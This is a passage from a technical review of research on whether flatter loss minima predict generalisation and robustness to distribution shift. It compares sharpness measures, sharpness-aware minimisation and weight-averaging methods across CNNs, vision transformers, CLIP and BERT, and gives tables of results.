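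One of the best measures was a worst-case sharpness that scales the perturbation of each weight to the weight's size. It is based on the largest perturbation that kept the training error at or below 10%, and a smaller perturbation means a sharper network. Kendall's tau between this sharpness and the gap was 0.48. Some measures taken from proven bounds did much worse. One of these, the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input, had a tau of −0.54, so networks with a worse bound tended to have smaller gaps.

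A single tau over all the networks can be misleading. They calculated that ranking the networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would give a tau of 0.36. They therefore also computed a granulated score, which takes tau within small groups of networks that differ in one setting, averages over the groups, and then averages over the seven settings. Depth alone has a granulated score of 0.11, compared with 0.52 for the scaled sharpness.

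Sharpness does less well when each setting is scored separately. In the table below, the last column ranks the networks by the setting itself, in the order researchers expected. For example, networks trained with a larger learning rate are ranked as having a smaller gap.

| Setting that varies | Tau for scaled sharpness | Tau for the setting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 |
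| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | −0.06 |

For the first four settings, sharpness predicts the gap about as well as the setting does, so anyone who knew how the networks were trained would learn little from measuring sharpness. It captures almost none of the effect of dropout, which switches off random units during training. It predicts better than the setting only for width and the choice of optimiser, and its scores for both are low.

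Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging generalization measures by their average error. Suppose a measure orders networks correctly in nine kinds of comparison but gets every pair wrong in a tenth kind. Its average error is only 10%, but the theory behind it is clearly wrong about something. The researchers trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs. They scored each measure by its worst result under any single change of settings, and all 24 failed completely under some change.

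This standard is harsh because a measure will usually fail at least one of so many comparisons. Dziugaite and colleagues use the failures to investigate why measures fail. Most measures worked well when the size of the training set changed. None worked well when width or depth changed, and measures based on the size of the weights did best when the learning rate changed.

They also give a simple example of a measure that predicts error without causing it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that uses the shortest weight vector separating the training examples by a fixed margin. Its error is provably low when this vector is short. But doubling the vector changes no prediction, so its length cannot affect the error. The vector is short and the error is low because the classes lie far apart. Sharpness could likewise predict error without causing it.

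### Vision transformers and CLIP

Andriushchenko and colleagues extended these comparisons to larger networks and to shifted data. Within each comparison, all the networks had the same architecture, and the researchers measured sharpness on the same unaltered training examples. They mainly used worst-case adaptive sharpness, in which each weight may move by a small fraction of its own size. This fraction was 0.2% for the networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers looked for a high correlation between sharpness and error across all the networks or, as a less demanding test, low error among the flattest networks regardless of how the rest performed.

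The first group was 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Other researchers had trained them on ImageNet from random weights with varying amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout. The models' error on ordinary test photographs ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there was plenty of variation to predict.

The second group consisted of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and 71 copies that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. The shifted test sets contain artistic renditions of the same kinds of object, sketches, and photographs selected because earlier classifiers got them wrong. The table gives Kendall's tau between sharpness and error for the middle of the three perturbation sizes tried with each measure. "Normalised" means that each network's outputs were first rescaled to a standard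 spread.

| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Sketches | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 transformers | worst case, normalised | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| 56 transformers | worst case | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 |
| 56 transformers | average, normalised | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 56 transformers | average | −0.44 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.47 |
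| 72 CLIP models | worst case, normalised | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 |
| 72 CLIP models | worst case | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| 72 CLIP models | average, normalised | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.06 |
| 72 CLIP models | average | 0.06 | −0.34 | −0.12 | −0.50 |

Most of the correlations on shifted data are negative, which means flatter networks tended to make more errors. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that neither pattern holds in any of these settings. That is fair for the worst-case measure they focus on, but in the third row, for transformers trained from random weights, normalised average-case sharpness had a moderate positive correlation with error on every test set.

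The exception did not hold for similar transformers that had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset. For these networks, the same measure gave correlations between −0.14 and −0.08 on the six test sets. When the researchers combined both groups, the networks with the extra training were clearly more accurate but about as sharp or sharper.

The third and fourth rows differ only in normalisation, but the value for ordinary photographs changes from 0.44 to −0.44. A likely reason is that, without normalisation, a network can look flat because it has fitted its training images too closely and become overconfident. Dropout and stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, also affect the measurements. Normalised worst-case sharpness separated the networks trained with these methods from the rest, but the two groups did not differ consistently in error. Within each group,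 networks with more weight decay made fewer errors on the shifted sets, but sharpness did not reflect this difference.

### Why flatter CLIP models did worse

Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the CLIP result to the learning rate used in fine-tuning. A high learning rate tends to leave a network in a flatter region, as the stability limit on curvature would suggest, but it also moves the weights farther from their starting point. CLIP learned its original features from a much larger and more varied dataset than ImageNet, and these features work on sketches and renditions as well as photographs. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate overwrites more of these features.

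Losing these features noticeably reduces accuracy only on shifted data, because fine-tuning replaces them with others that suit ordinary ImageNet photographs. A higher learning rate therefore raises the error on sketches while also lowering sharpness, so sharpness and this error are negatively correlated even if neither affects the other.

This explanation fits the data. Networks fine-tuned at higher learning rates were flatter, and they made more errors on the renditions, sketches and hard photographs. But the comparison was not controlled, because several other settings varied at the same time, and the models did not form clear groups within which the researchers could look for a separate effect of sharpness. The result also depends on perturbation size. With the largest size they tried, normalised average-case sharpness had correlations of 0.26 on renditions and 0.23 on hard photographs.

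The CLIP models also show a weakness in the intuitive picture of a valley that shifts slightly sideways. The ImageNet loss is computed from photographs, so it need not rise when a network loses the ability to recognise sketches. If the loss landscape is flat in a direction that destroys this ability, nothing in training prevents the weights from drifting in that direction.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

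Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 50 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, that other researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI with identical settings. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies were all trained with the same learning rate, so it cannot explain differences between them. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

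All the copies did about equally well on ordinary MNLI examples, but they differed greatly on HANS, a test set built to catch classifiers that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A classifier that does this will wrongly answer that "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" implies "The judge thanked the lawyer". On the part of HANS that tests this shortcut, error rates ranged from 45% to 95% across the copies.

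For worst-case adaptive sharpness at the smallest perturbation size, no correlation with error exceeded 0.04, either on MNLI or on three parts of HANS, so sharpness could not be used to identify the copies that had avoided the shortcut. On the part of HANS with shared words, all 12 versions of sharpness tested had negative correlations with error, which is worse for the flat-minima hypothesis than no correlation. One average-case version reached −0.58. With 50 networks, chance alone rarely pushes tau beyond about 0.2 in either direction. Picking the most extreme of 12 related values exaggerates the effect, but the pattern is hard to dismiss as noise, and the networks did not differ in any training setting that could have produced it. On another part of HANS, average-case sharpness had weak positive correlations of up to 0.24.

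Other geometric properties may separate such networks better. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked at the loss between networks instead of the curvature around each one. Given two networks with weights w₁ and w₂, they followed the straight line

w(t) = (1 − t)w₁ + t w₂

from t = 0 to t = 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the networks are linearly connected. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

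They fine-tuned text classifiers on MNLI and on two other tasks, detecting duplicate questions and judging whether sentences are grammatical. In each task the networks formed clusters. Loss stayed low along the straight line between two networks in the same cluster, but there were barriers between those networks and the ones outside it. Networks in different clusters used different strategies on specially written test sets. On MNLI, the networks in one cluster behaved under distribution shift as if they ignored word order, while those in another relied on shortcuts based on sentence structure.

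The loss landscape can therefore carry information about OOD behaviour that each network's accuracy on ordinary test data does not reveal. But connectivity only sorts networks into groups, and finding out which group is more robust still requires testing at least one member of each on shifted data. Networks separated by a barrier can also use the same strategy. In the two-weight network, the minima u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 compute the same function, but the line between them passes through the saddle point at the origin, where the loss is 1. Barriers between networks that use the same strategy are less likely among copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

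### When groups hide or reverse a trend

Andriushchenko and colleagues considered whether dataset size or the use of transformers might explain the missing correlation. They trained 200 convolutional networks (18-layer ResNets) and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, the augmentation, the use of mixup (training on blends of two images), and the strength of SAM (a training method meant to find flat minima). They kept only networks with at most 1% training error, so that the measurements would reflect curvature at a minimum rather than a remaining slope.

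Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup, sharper networks clearly had higher test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error was only 0.30 with normalised outputs and −0.36 without. On corrupted images, the correlations were 0.18 and −0.42.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group weakens or reverses when the groups are combined. Take six hypothetical networks:

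| Training | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 1, 2, 3 | 26%, 28%, 30% |
| With augmentation | 11, 12, 13 | 10%, 12%, 14% |

Within each row, the sharper network always has the higher error, so tau is 1. If we combine the rows, the 6 pairs within rows still follow this trend, but the 9 pairs across rows go the opposite way because augmentation raised sharpness and lowered error. The pooled tau is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. With four equal groups of 50 networks, the pooled tau could be as low as −0.51 even if tau is 1 within every group.

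Both figures are correct, but the correlation within a group is relevant to choosing between networks trained with the same augmentation, while the pooled one is relevant to choosing between networks trained in different ways. Both are also distorted by confounding, which arises when a third factor affects both quantities. Within the groups, the learning rate still varied, and networks trained with higher rates had lower adaptive sharpness. For ResNets trained from random weights, higher rates often improve accuracy as well, which could produce the correlation by itself.

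The transformer results support this suspicion. Sharpness also fell as the learning rate rose, but it had no strong positive correlation with test error, even within groups. Across all the transformers, tau for one version of worst-case adaptive sharpness was −0.68 on ordinary images and −0.63 on corrupted ones. Many had the same error although their sharpness differed tenfold.

Invariance to rescaling did not make the measures better predictors here. Among the ResNets, across four perturbation sizes, plain worst-case sharpness, which rescaling can inflate, had correlations of 0.29 to 0.30 with ordinary error and 0.23 to 0.24 with error on corrupted images. The adaptive versions had correlations of −0.62 to 0.24 with error on corrupted images, depending on the perturbation and the normalisation.

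### Choosing a network before the images degrade

More recent results on corrupted images are more favorable to sharpness. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated the approach of Jiang and colleagues with a small three-layer network, a 32-layer ResNet and a Network in Network model. They trained on CIFAR-10 and evaluated on CIFAR-10-C and on CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of gradually perturbed images. The main quantity to predict was training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images. They computed every measure from ordinary CIFAR-10 data before using any altered images.

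They used three tests, including the granulated Kendall score, on which many sharpness measures scored positively for both the ordinary gap and the gap on altered images. This makes sharpness the most consistent of the families they compared. Scores were generally weaker when they replaced training accuracy with accuracy on ordinary test images, to measure only the accuracy lost through the alterations.

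Another test compared pairs of training configurations that differed in one setting and counted how often a measure ranked the networks in the wrong order. Averages hid large differences between settings, much as Dziugaite and colleagues had warned. For Network in Network on corrupted images, many measures were wrong about half the time or more when the learning rate varied. When weight decay varied, several sharpness measures and some others were much more reliable.

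The last test, which resembles a practical decision, uses a measure to select one network from each of 26 sets of candidates. The measure's regret is the selected network's gap minus the smallest gap in the set, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. Regret is 0 for the best choice and 1 for the worst.

| Rule for choosing a network | Average regret | 95% interval | Choice among the best 20% |
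|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest weight-scaled sharpness | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% |
| Smallest gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% |
| Lowest plain sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 | 62% |
| Highest accuracy on held-out ordinary images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% |
| Lowest training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 | 50% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% |

Choosing the flattest network is far better than choosing at random, but only slightly better than choosing by accuracy on held-out images. The intervals for the two rules overlap heavily, and both rules found a network among the best 20% equally often. Many of the candidate sets share architectures and training runs, which the intervals do not account for. The input gradient, which did as well as sharpness, measures how fast the loss changes as the image changes, not the shape of the loss landscape in weight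 space.

Nakai and colleagues stress that a network can have a narrow gap and still be inaccurate. This should matter less in their main analysis, because they kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. A misclassified example adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so such a network can misclassify at most about 1.4% of its training images, and nearly all the variation in the gap should come from the corrupted images. However, they did not fix this threshold in advance, and some comparisons between families of measures changed when they removed it.

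### Sharper networks with fewer errors

Mason-Williams and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. For each of ten random seeds, they trained six networks that differed only in regularisation, with the same starting weights and the same order of training examples. They measured accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images. They also measured calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. The table gives averages for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Higher values of both sharpness measures, including the one called "relative flatness", mean a sharper minimum. The "Drop" column gives the difference between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on corrupted images.

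| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Drop | Calibration error | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 58.6% | 13.4 | 0.186 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 13.5 | 0.174 | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 13.1 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 67.1% | 13.1 | 0.096 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 19.8 | 0.077 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
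| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 19.4 | 0.014 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The unregularised baseline was the flattest network, with the lowest test accuracy and the worst calibration. The network trained with augmentation and SAM was the sharpest by both measures, the most accurate on corrupted images and the best calibrated. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, with the same combination raising accuracy on corrupted images from 38.8% to 45.4%.

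There were exceptions. Weight decay alone made the CIFAR-10 networks sharper without making them more accurate on either kind of image. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SAM alone lowered the Fisher–Rao norm while raising test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%. On CIFAR-10, SAM with a very small radius made the networks flatter and slightly better than the baseline. A radius a hundred times larger raised the Fisher–Rao norm to 8.7 and test accuracy to 83.5%, but doubling that radius made the networks sharper still and reduced accuracy to 62.9%. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that no particular level of sharpness is best across tasks and architectures.

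Whether the sharper networks are more robust depends on how robustness is measured. In 14 of the 15 pairs of rows in the table, the row with the higher Fisher–Rao norm has lower error on corrupted images (τ = −0.87 between sharpness and error). But sharper networks also tend to lose more accuracy when the images degrade (τ = +0.33 between sharpness and the drop), although a few of those pairs are nearly tied. Augmentation raised accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted images, but more on ordinary ones, so the drop grew.

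Their explanation is that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a small experiment, they trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap between the rings shrank. This shows that a sharp minimum need not be a sign of memorisation. But the experiment compares different learning problems, so it does not explain why networks trained on the same problem differ.

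In a second experiment, they randomised some or all of the CIFAR-10 training labels. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 with the true labels to 283 with entirely random ones. This result is harder to interpret because they computed sharpness with the true labels for every network, and a network that has memorised random labels is not at a minimum of the loss on the true ones. The square of the norm grew very roughly in proportion to the share of randomised labels, as one would expect if it mainly reflected the network's mistakes. Relative flatness, which depends on the network's probabilities but not on the labels, rose only from 34 to 47.

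Differences in confidence could explain much of the regularisation result more simply. Both measures in the table shrink towards zero as a network becomes more confident in its answers on the training images. The baseline networks had 100% training accuracy, while the networks with augmentation and SAM reached about 97.7%, so they had fitted the training images less closely. Lower confidence would make a network sharper by these measures. It would also improve calibration, since unregularised networks tend to be overconfident. Networks trained with SAM but without augmentation also reached 100% training accuracy, and they were only two to three times sharper than the baseline, rather than a hundred times.

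This could also reconcile the studies. Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a fixed loss, and Nakai and colleagues excluded networks with a high loss, so the networks in each study fitted their training data about equally closely. In those comparisons, flatter networks tended to have narrower gaps. Where the closeness of the fit varied, unnormalised sharpness often showed the opposite relationship. The BERT results are harder to explain this way, because most of the correlations between sharpness and HANS error remained negative after the outputs were normalised.

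Mason-Williams and colleagues also warn against pooling networks trained in different ways. Flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps among those trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Batch size and learning rate shifted the sharpness of whole groups. Mixing these groups could produce a trend in either direction, depending on how many networks came from each.

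### From correlation to cause

If a training setting affects sharpness and error separately, flattening the network by some other means would not reduce the error. Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of this. If one or two settings explained the whole correlation, then once those settings were known, sharpness would not help predict which of two networks had the wider gap.

They fixed every choice of up to two settings and recorded how much of the remaining uncertainty sharpness removed. The lowest figure for their weight-scaled measure was 5.4%. That is small, but it is higher than for the norm-based measures they reported, and about what the true gap would give with random noise of standard deviation 0.05 added. So no two settings account for the whole correlation, but three or more together might. They could not fix all seven, because each group would then contain only one network, with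 nothing to compare it with.

Mason-Williams and colleagues matched the seeds, which gives a firmer result about regularisation. Since nothing else changed, the regularisation must have caused the increases in both sharpness and accuracy. Accuracy might still have risen further if the networks had stayed flat, and the researchers say that the causal question is unresolved.

The correlations in the fine-tuned CLIP and BERT models are enough to refute the rule that flatter networks are always more robust. Correlations can also be enough for choosing a network, because flatness can predict robustness without causing it, provided that the candidates were trained in much the same way as the networks on which the correlation was checked. But correlations don't show whether making a given network flatter would make it more robust. Testing that requires lowering the sharpness on purpose and measuring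 the errors on shifted data.

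## Experiments that train networks to be flat

Most experiments that lower sharpness on purpose use either sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) or weight averaging.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Ordinary training looks for weights w where the loss L(w) is low. SAM looks for weights where the worst loss nearby is low, meaning the maximum of L(w + ε) over all changes ε of length at most ρ. Finding that maximum exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it. For each batch, it does the following:

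1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/|g|. If the loss rose like a tilted plane, this would be the worst point within reach.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step there, using the second gradient in place of the first.

Each step needs two gradients, so it costs about twice as much as a step of SGD.

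The two-weight network shows how this leads to flatter minima. Suppose training has almost reached the minimum at u = 10, v = 0.1, with the product uv slightly above 1. The gradient is close to zero, so ordinary gradient descent has nearly stopped. SAM still moves the full distance ρ uphill. With ρ = 0.01, it arrives at about u = 10.0001, v = 0.11, where the slope is 0.022 in u and 2.0 in v. SAM then applies these slopes to the original weights, so a learning rate of 0.001 lowers v by 0.002 and u by 0.000022. If uv is slightly below 1 instead, the step raises v by the same amount but raises u by only 0.000018. As the weights alternate between the two sides of the valley, u therefore gradually decreases, which moves the weights towards flatter minima. The network computes the same function at every minimum along the way, so in this example SAM reduces sharpness without changing what the network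 does. In a larger network, SAM can also change the function.

SAM works well on ordinary test data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* compared it with SGD, allowing SGD up to twice as many passes through the data because each SGD step takes less computation. With basic augmentation and the shorter training schedule, SAM lowered the error of a wide residual network from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. The error of PyramidNet, a larger network, fell from 19.7% to 14.6% on CIFAR-100.

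Two details in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* suggest that these gains may not come simply from lower sharpness. First, SAM's second gradient leaves out a term that arises because the uphill move depends on w. Including the term follows the sharpness objective more closely, but it made performance worse in an initial experiment. Second, when several processors share a batch, SAM works better if each one moves uphill on its own part of the batch than if all of them use a common direction, although the common direction is closer to the worst direction for the full training loss.

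### Averaging the weights of one run

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) starts from a network that has already trained for some time. Training continues with a high or cyclical learning rate, and the program saves a copy of the weights every few passes through the data. The final network uses the average of these copies, usually fewer than ten.

With a high learning rate, SGD doesn't settle at the bottom of a valley, because batch noise keeps pushing it towards the sides. Suppose the loss in one direction is zero between −1 and 1 and rises steeply outside that range. Networks at −0.9 and 0.9 both have zero loss, but moving either of them 0.5 outward raises its loss sharply. Their average, at 0, can move 0.5 either way with no rise in loss. The effect is stronger with many weights. If 100 saved networks each lie at a distance d from the centre of the valley in independent directions, their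 average lies only about d/10 from it. Networks saved during one run are not independent, so averaging them reduces the distance by less.

This argument holds only if the valley has a flat floor and steeper walls. In a quadratic valley the curvature is the same everywhere, so averaging lowers the loss but leaves the Hessian unchanged. The saved networks also have to lie in the same low-loss region, with no barrier between them.

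Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) adapted stochastic weight averaging to distribution shift in *SWAD*. They argued that a handful of saved networks is too few to find the centre of a region with 23 million dimensions, the number of weights in the 50-layer ResNet they used. Their method, stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD), therefore averages the weights from every step in a part of the training run chosen using the loss on held-out images. Averaging begins when this loss first stops improving for a set number of steps, and ends when it has stayed above a tolerance for another set number. This leaves out weights from before the network has learned the task and from after it has begun to overfit.

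### Results on unseen domains

DomainBed is a collection of datasets with a common test procedure for domain generalisation, which means performing well on a kind of data absent from training. One of its datasets, PACS, has about 10,000 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers fine-tune a network on three of the styles, test it on the fourth, and repeat this for each style. They choose the settings using held-out images from the training styles, so the test style doesn't influence the choice.

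Cha and colleagues tested SWAD on five DomainBed datasets, starting from a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on unseen domains, and the average covers all five datasets, including PACS.

| Training method | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| SAM | 79.4% | 69.6% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 64.5% |
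| SWAD | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| SWAD and SAM | 78.5% | 69.9% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 65.5% |

SWAD improved accuracy on every dataset. Its average was 1.6 points higher than the average of the best earlier results on each dataset, which came from several methods. SAM gained only 1.2 points on average and did worse than ordinary training on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs taken by automatic cameras in different places.

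Cha and colleagues then checked whether SWAD had found flatter regions. On PACS, they moved the weights a fixed distance in 100 random directions and averaged the rise in loss, on both the training styles and the unseen one. By this measure, SWAD found flatter regions than ordinary training, SAM and SWA, which matches the flat-minima hypothesis.

*Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces FAD, a variant of SAM designed to reduce two quantities together. The first is the largest rise in loss within a radius ρ, which SAM also targets, and the second is ρ times the largest gradient within that radius. At the minimum of a quadratic valley whose Hessian has largest eigenvalue λ, these equal ρ²λ/2 and ρ²λ, so both penalise the same curvature. They can differ where the loss isn't quadratic. For example, a radius that reaches over a ridge into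 the next valley can contain steep slopes even if the loss there is not much higher. FAD estimates both effects from differences between gradients at nearby points, which takes four gradients per step but avoids computing the Hessian.

"Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization" compares its optimiser, FAD, with eight others on five DomainBed datasets, including PACS, and on NICO++. It reports that FAD reached the highest accuracy and found minima with lower Hessian eigenvalues than SAM did. But the size of such gains depends on the baseline. Most work on DomainBed uses Adam by default, and in this comparison a variant of Adam with a different form of weight decay beat standard Adam on five of the six datasets.

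Studies disagree about whether Adam or SGD does better on PACS. Zhang and colleagues found an accuracy of 84.2% with Adam and 79.9% with SGD. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) found 83.9% with Adam and 87.0% with SGD with momentum. In the same study, SAM reached 86.7%, clearly better than Adam but no better than SGD. On Amazon-WILDS, a collection of product reviews, SAM was the best of the three on both ordinary and shifted data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SGD is more sensitive to its settings. DomainBed allows only 20 trials to choose them, while earlier work that favoured SGD used hundreds. The seven-point difference between the two SGD results on PACS is much larger than the average gain from any flatness method in the table above.

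### Eight versions of SAM

Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared SAM and seven variants with Adam on four shifts:

- Rotated MNIST turns the handwritten digits by 60 degrees.
- Color MNIST adds 1 to every pixel value, so that values between 0 and 1 become values between 1 and 2.
- Covertype asks for the type of forest at a location, training on places near water and testing on places farther away.
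- Portraits asks for the gender of people in American high-school photographs, training on the oldest and testing on the newest.

The networks were small, with four convolutional layers for images and three ordinary layers for the forest data. The table gives accuracy on the shifted data for Adam, the original SAM and four of the variants.

| Optimiser | How it differs from SAM | Rotated MNIST | Color MNIST | Covertype | Portraits |
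|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | no uphill move | 25.3% | 85.0% | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| SAM | – | 26.1% | 93.9% | 72.3% | 87.8% |
| FisherSAM | scales the uphill move using an estimate of the Fisher information | 27.2% | 96.5% | 73.1% | 88.7% |
| FriendlySAM | removes from the uphill move the part shared with recent batches | 26.8% | 95.6% | 73.6% | 90.8% |
| LookSAM | computes the second gradient only every few steps | 25.8% | 96.3% | 72.8% | 88.1% |
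| NoSAM | perturbs only the normalisation layers | 24.8% | 95.3% | 72.5% | 87.7% |

Schapiro and Zhao report that SAM beat Adam by an average of 4.76%, and that the strongest variants beat it by 8.01%. These are relative gains, so a rise from 86.43% to 87.77% on Portraits counts as 1.55%. In percentage points, the average gains are about 3.4 for SAM and 5.5 for the strongest variants. The figure for the strongest variants uses whichever variant did best on each dataset, which nobody could know in advance. The best single variant, FriendlySAM, gained about 5.1 points on average.

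Nearly two thirds of SAM's average gain comes from Color MNIST, where Adam's results also varied most between runs, with a spread of 4.9 points. On Rotated MNIST, SAM's gain of 0.8 points is less than half the spread of Adam's results. Schapiro and Zhao also report a learning rate of 0.01 for SAM and 0.001 for Adam, though they call both the default. If these figures are right, the tenfold difference could explain part of the gain, since the learning rate affects both sharpness and accuracy.

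The variants' results are hard to explain if accuracy improves simply because the whole landscape around the network is flatter. NoSAM moves only the small set of weights in the normalisation layers, yet its average gain of 3.5 points matches SAM's. LookSAM reuses an old estimate of the uphill correction in most steps and gains 4.2 points. Perhaps these shortcuts flatten the landscape as effectively as SAM, but the comparison ranks the optimisers by accuracy, not by the sharpness of the networks they produce.

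A second experiment used gradual domain adaptation, in which a network labels unlabelled data from a series of intermediate domains and trains on its own labels. On Rotated MNIST, Adam's accuracy rose from 25.3% without intermediate domains to 93.8% with 50 of them, and SAM reached 94.5%. Across the four datasets, SAM beat Adam by only about 0.7 points on average, and one of the variants that use less compute did almost nine points worse than Adam on Rotated MNIST. Intermediate data therefore helped far more than flatness did in the only setting where the comparison included both.

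Schapiro and Zhao also derive bounds on OOD error that include sharpness. But for gradual adaptation, their bound shrinks no faster with more data than an earlier bound that doesn't include sharpness, and its extra terms make it looser. They describe this as a disconnect between the theory of SAM and its performance.

### Averaging as a cheap ensemble

The SWAD results suggest that flatness improves out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, but they do not establish it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls the relationship between the two "not totally clear yet". Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) offer the most developed alternative explanation in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They argue that averaging weights works because it imitates an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged.

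Suppose two nearby settings of the two-weight network are u = 1.2, v = 0.8 and u = 0.8, v = 1.2. Both output 0.96, so their average prediction is also 0.96. Averaging the weights gives u = v = 1 and an output of 1. The two predictions differ by 0.04, the square of the 0.2 by which each weight differs from its average. In general, the first-order effects of these weight differences cancel, so a network with averaged weights behaves like an ensemble of the original networks, as long as their weights are close together.

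For squared error, the expected error of an average of M networks is then approximately

bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance,

plus a term that grows with the distance between the networks. Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much a single run's prediction differs from that average, and covariance measures how far different runs err in the same direction. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.8, averaging 20 networks reduces the sum of the last two terms from 1 to 0.81. With a covariance of 0.2, it falls to 0.24. Networks that make different mistakes are therefore more useful to average.

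Ramé and colleagues link variance and bias to two kinds of shift. They derive, for very wide networks and under simplifying assumptions, that variance grows when the inputs are unfamiliar but the labelling rule stays the same, because training constrains the predictions less. When the rule changes, the bias grows, and averaging cannot reduce it. As expected, their method failed on ColoredMNIST, where a colour that goes with one label in training goes with the opposite label in testing.

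DiWA averages networks from separate fine-tuning runs that share the same starting weights but differ in settings such as the learning rate and augmentation. An experiment on OfficeHome compared averages of up to 60 networks from separate runs with averages of up to 60 networks saved during a single run. Both kinds of average started at the same accuracy on the unseen domain and improved as more networks were added, but the average from separate runs improved more. When the settings or starting weights differed too much, the average could perform worse than the individual networks, presumably because they no longer shared a low-loss region.

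The direct evidence against flatness comes from combining the methods. On OfficeHome with artworks as the unseen domain, Ramé and colleagues measured the Hessian trace for SAM and for a simple moving average (MA) of the weights in one run. SAM was about as flat as MA or flatter, but it was less accurate on the artworks. Using both gave the flattest networks of all, yet they were less accurate than those with MA alone. DiWA showed the same pattern:

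| Networks in the average | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.9% | 63.5% |
| 20 | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| 60 | 67.7% | 67.4% |

SAM slightly helped a single network, by an amount well within the variation between runs, and slightly hurt the averages. SWAD also lost 1.4 points on average when Cha and colleagues added SAM. Ramé and colleagues found that networks saved during a SAM run had more mistakes in common than networks saved during an ordinary run. This fits their explanation, since SAM would reduce the diversity that makes averaging useful.

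DiWA's headline result is weaker evidence. It averaged 68.0% accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets, compared with 66.9% for SWAD, but it used 60 runs and a better starting point for the final classifier. MA reached 67.1% from the same starting point with only one run. When the classifier started from random weights, as is usual, averaging 20 separate runs gave 66.8% and MA gave 66.6%, so the extra diversity from separate runs added little.

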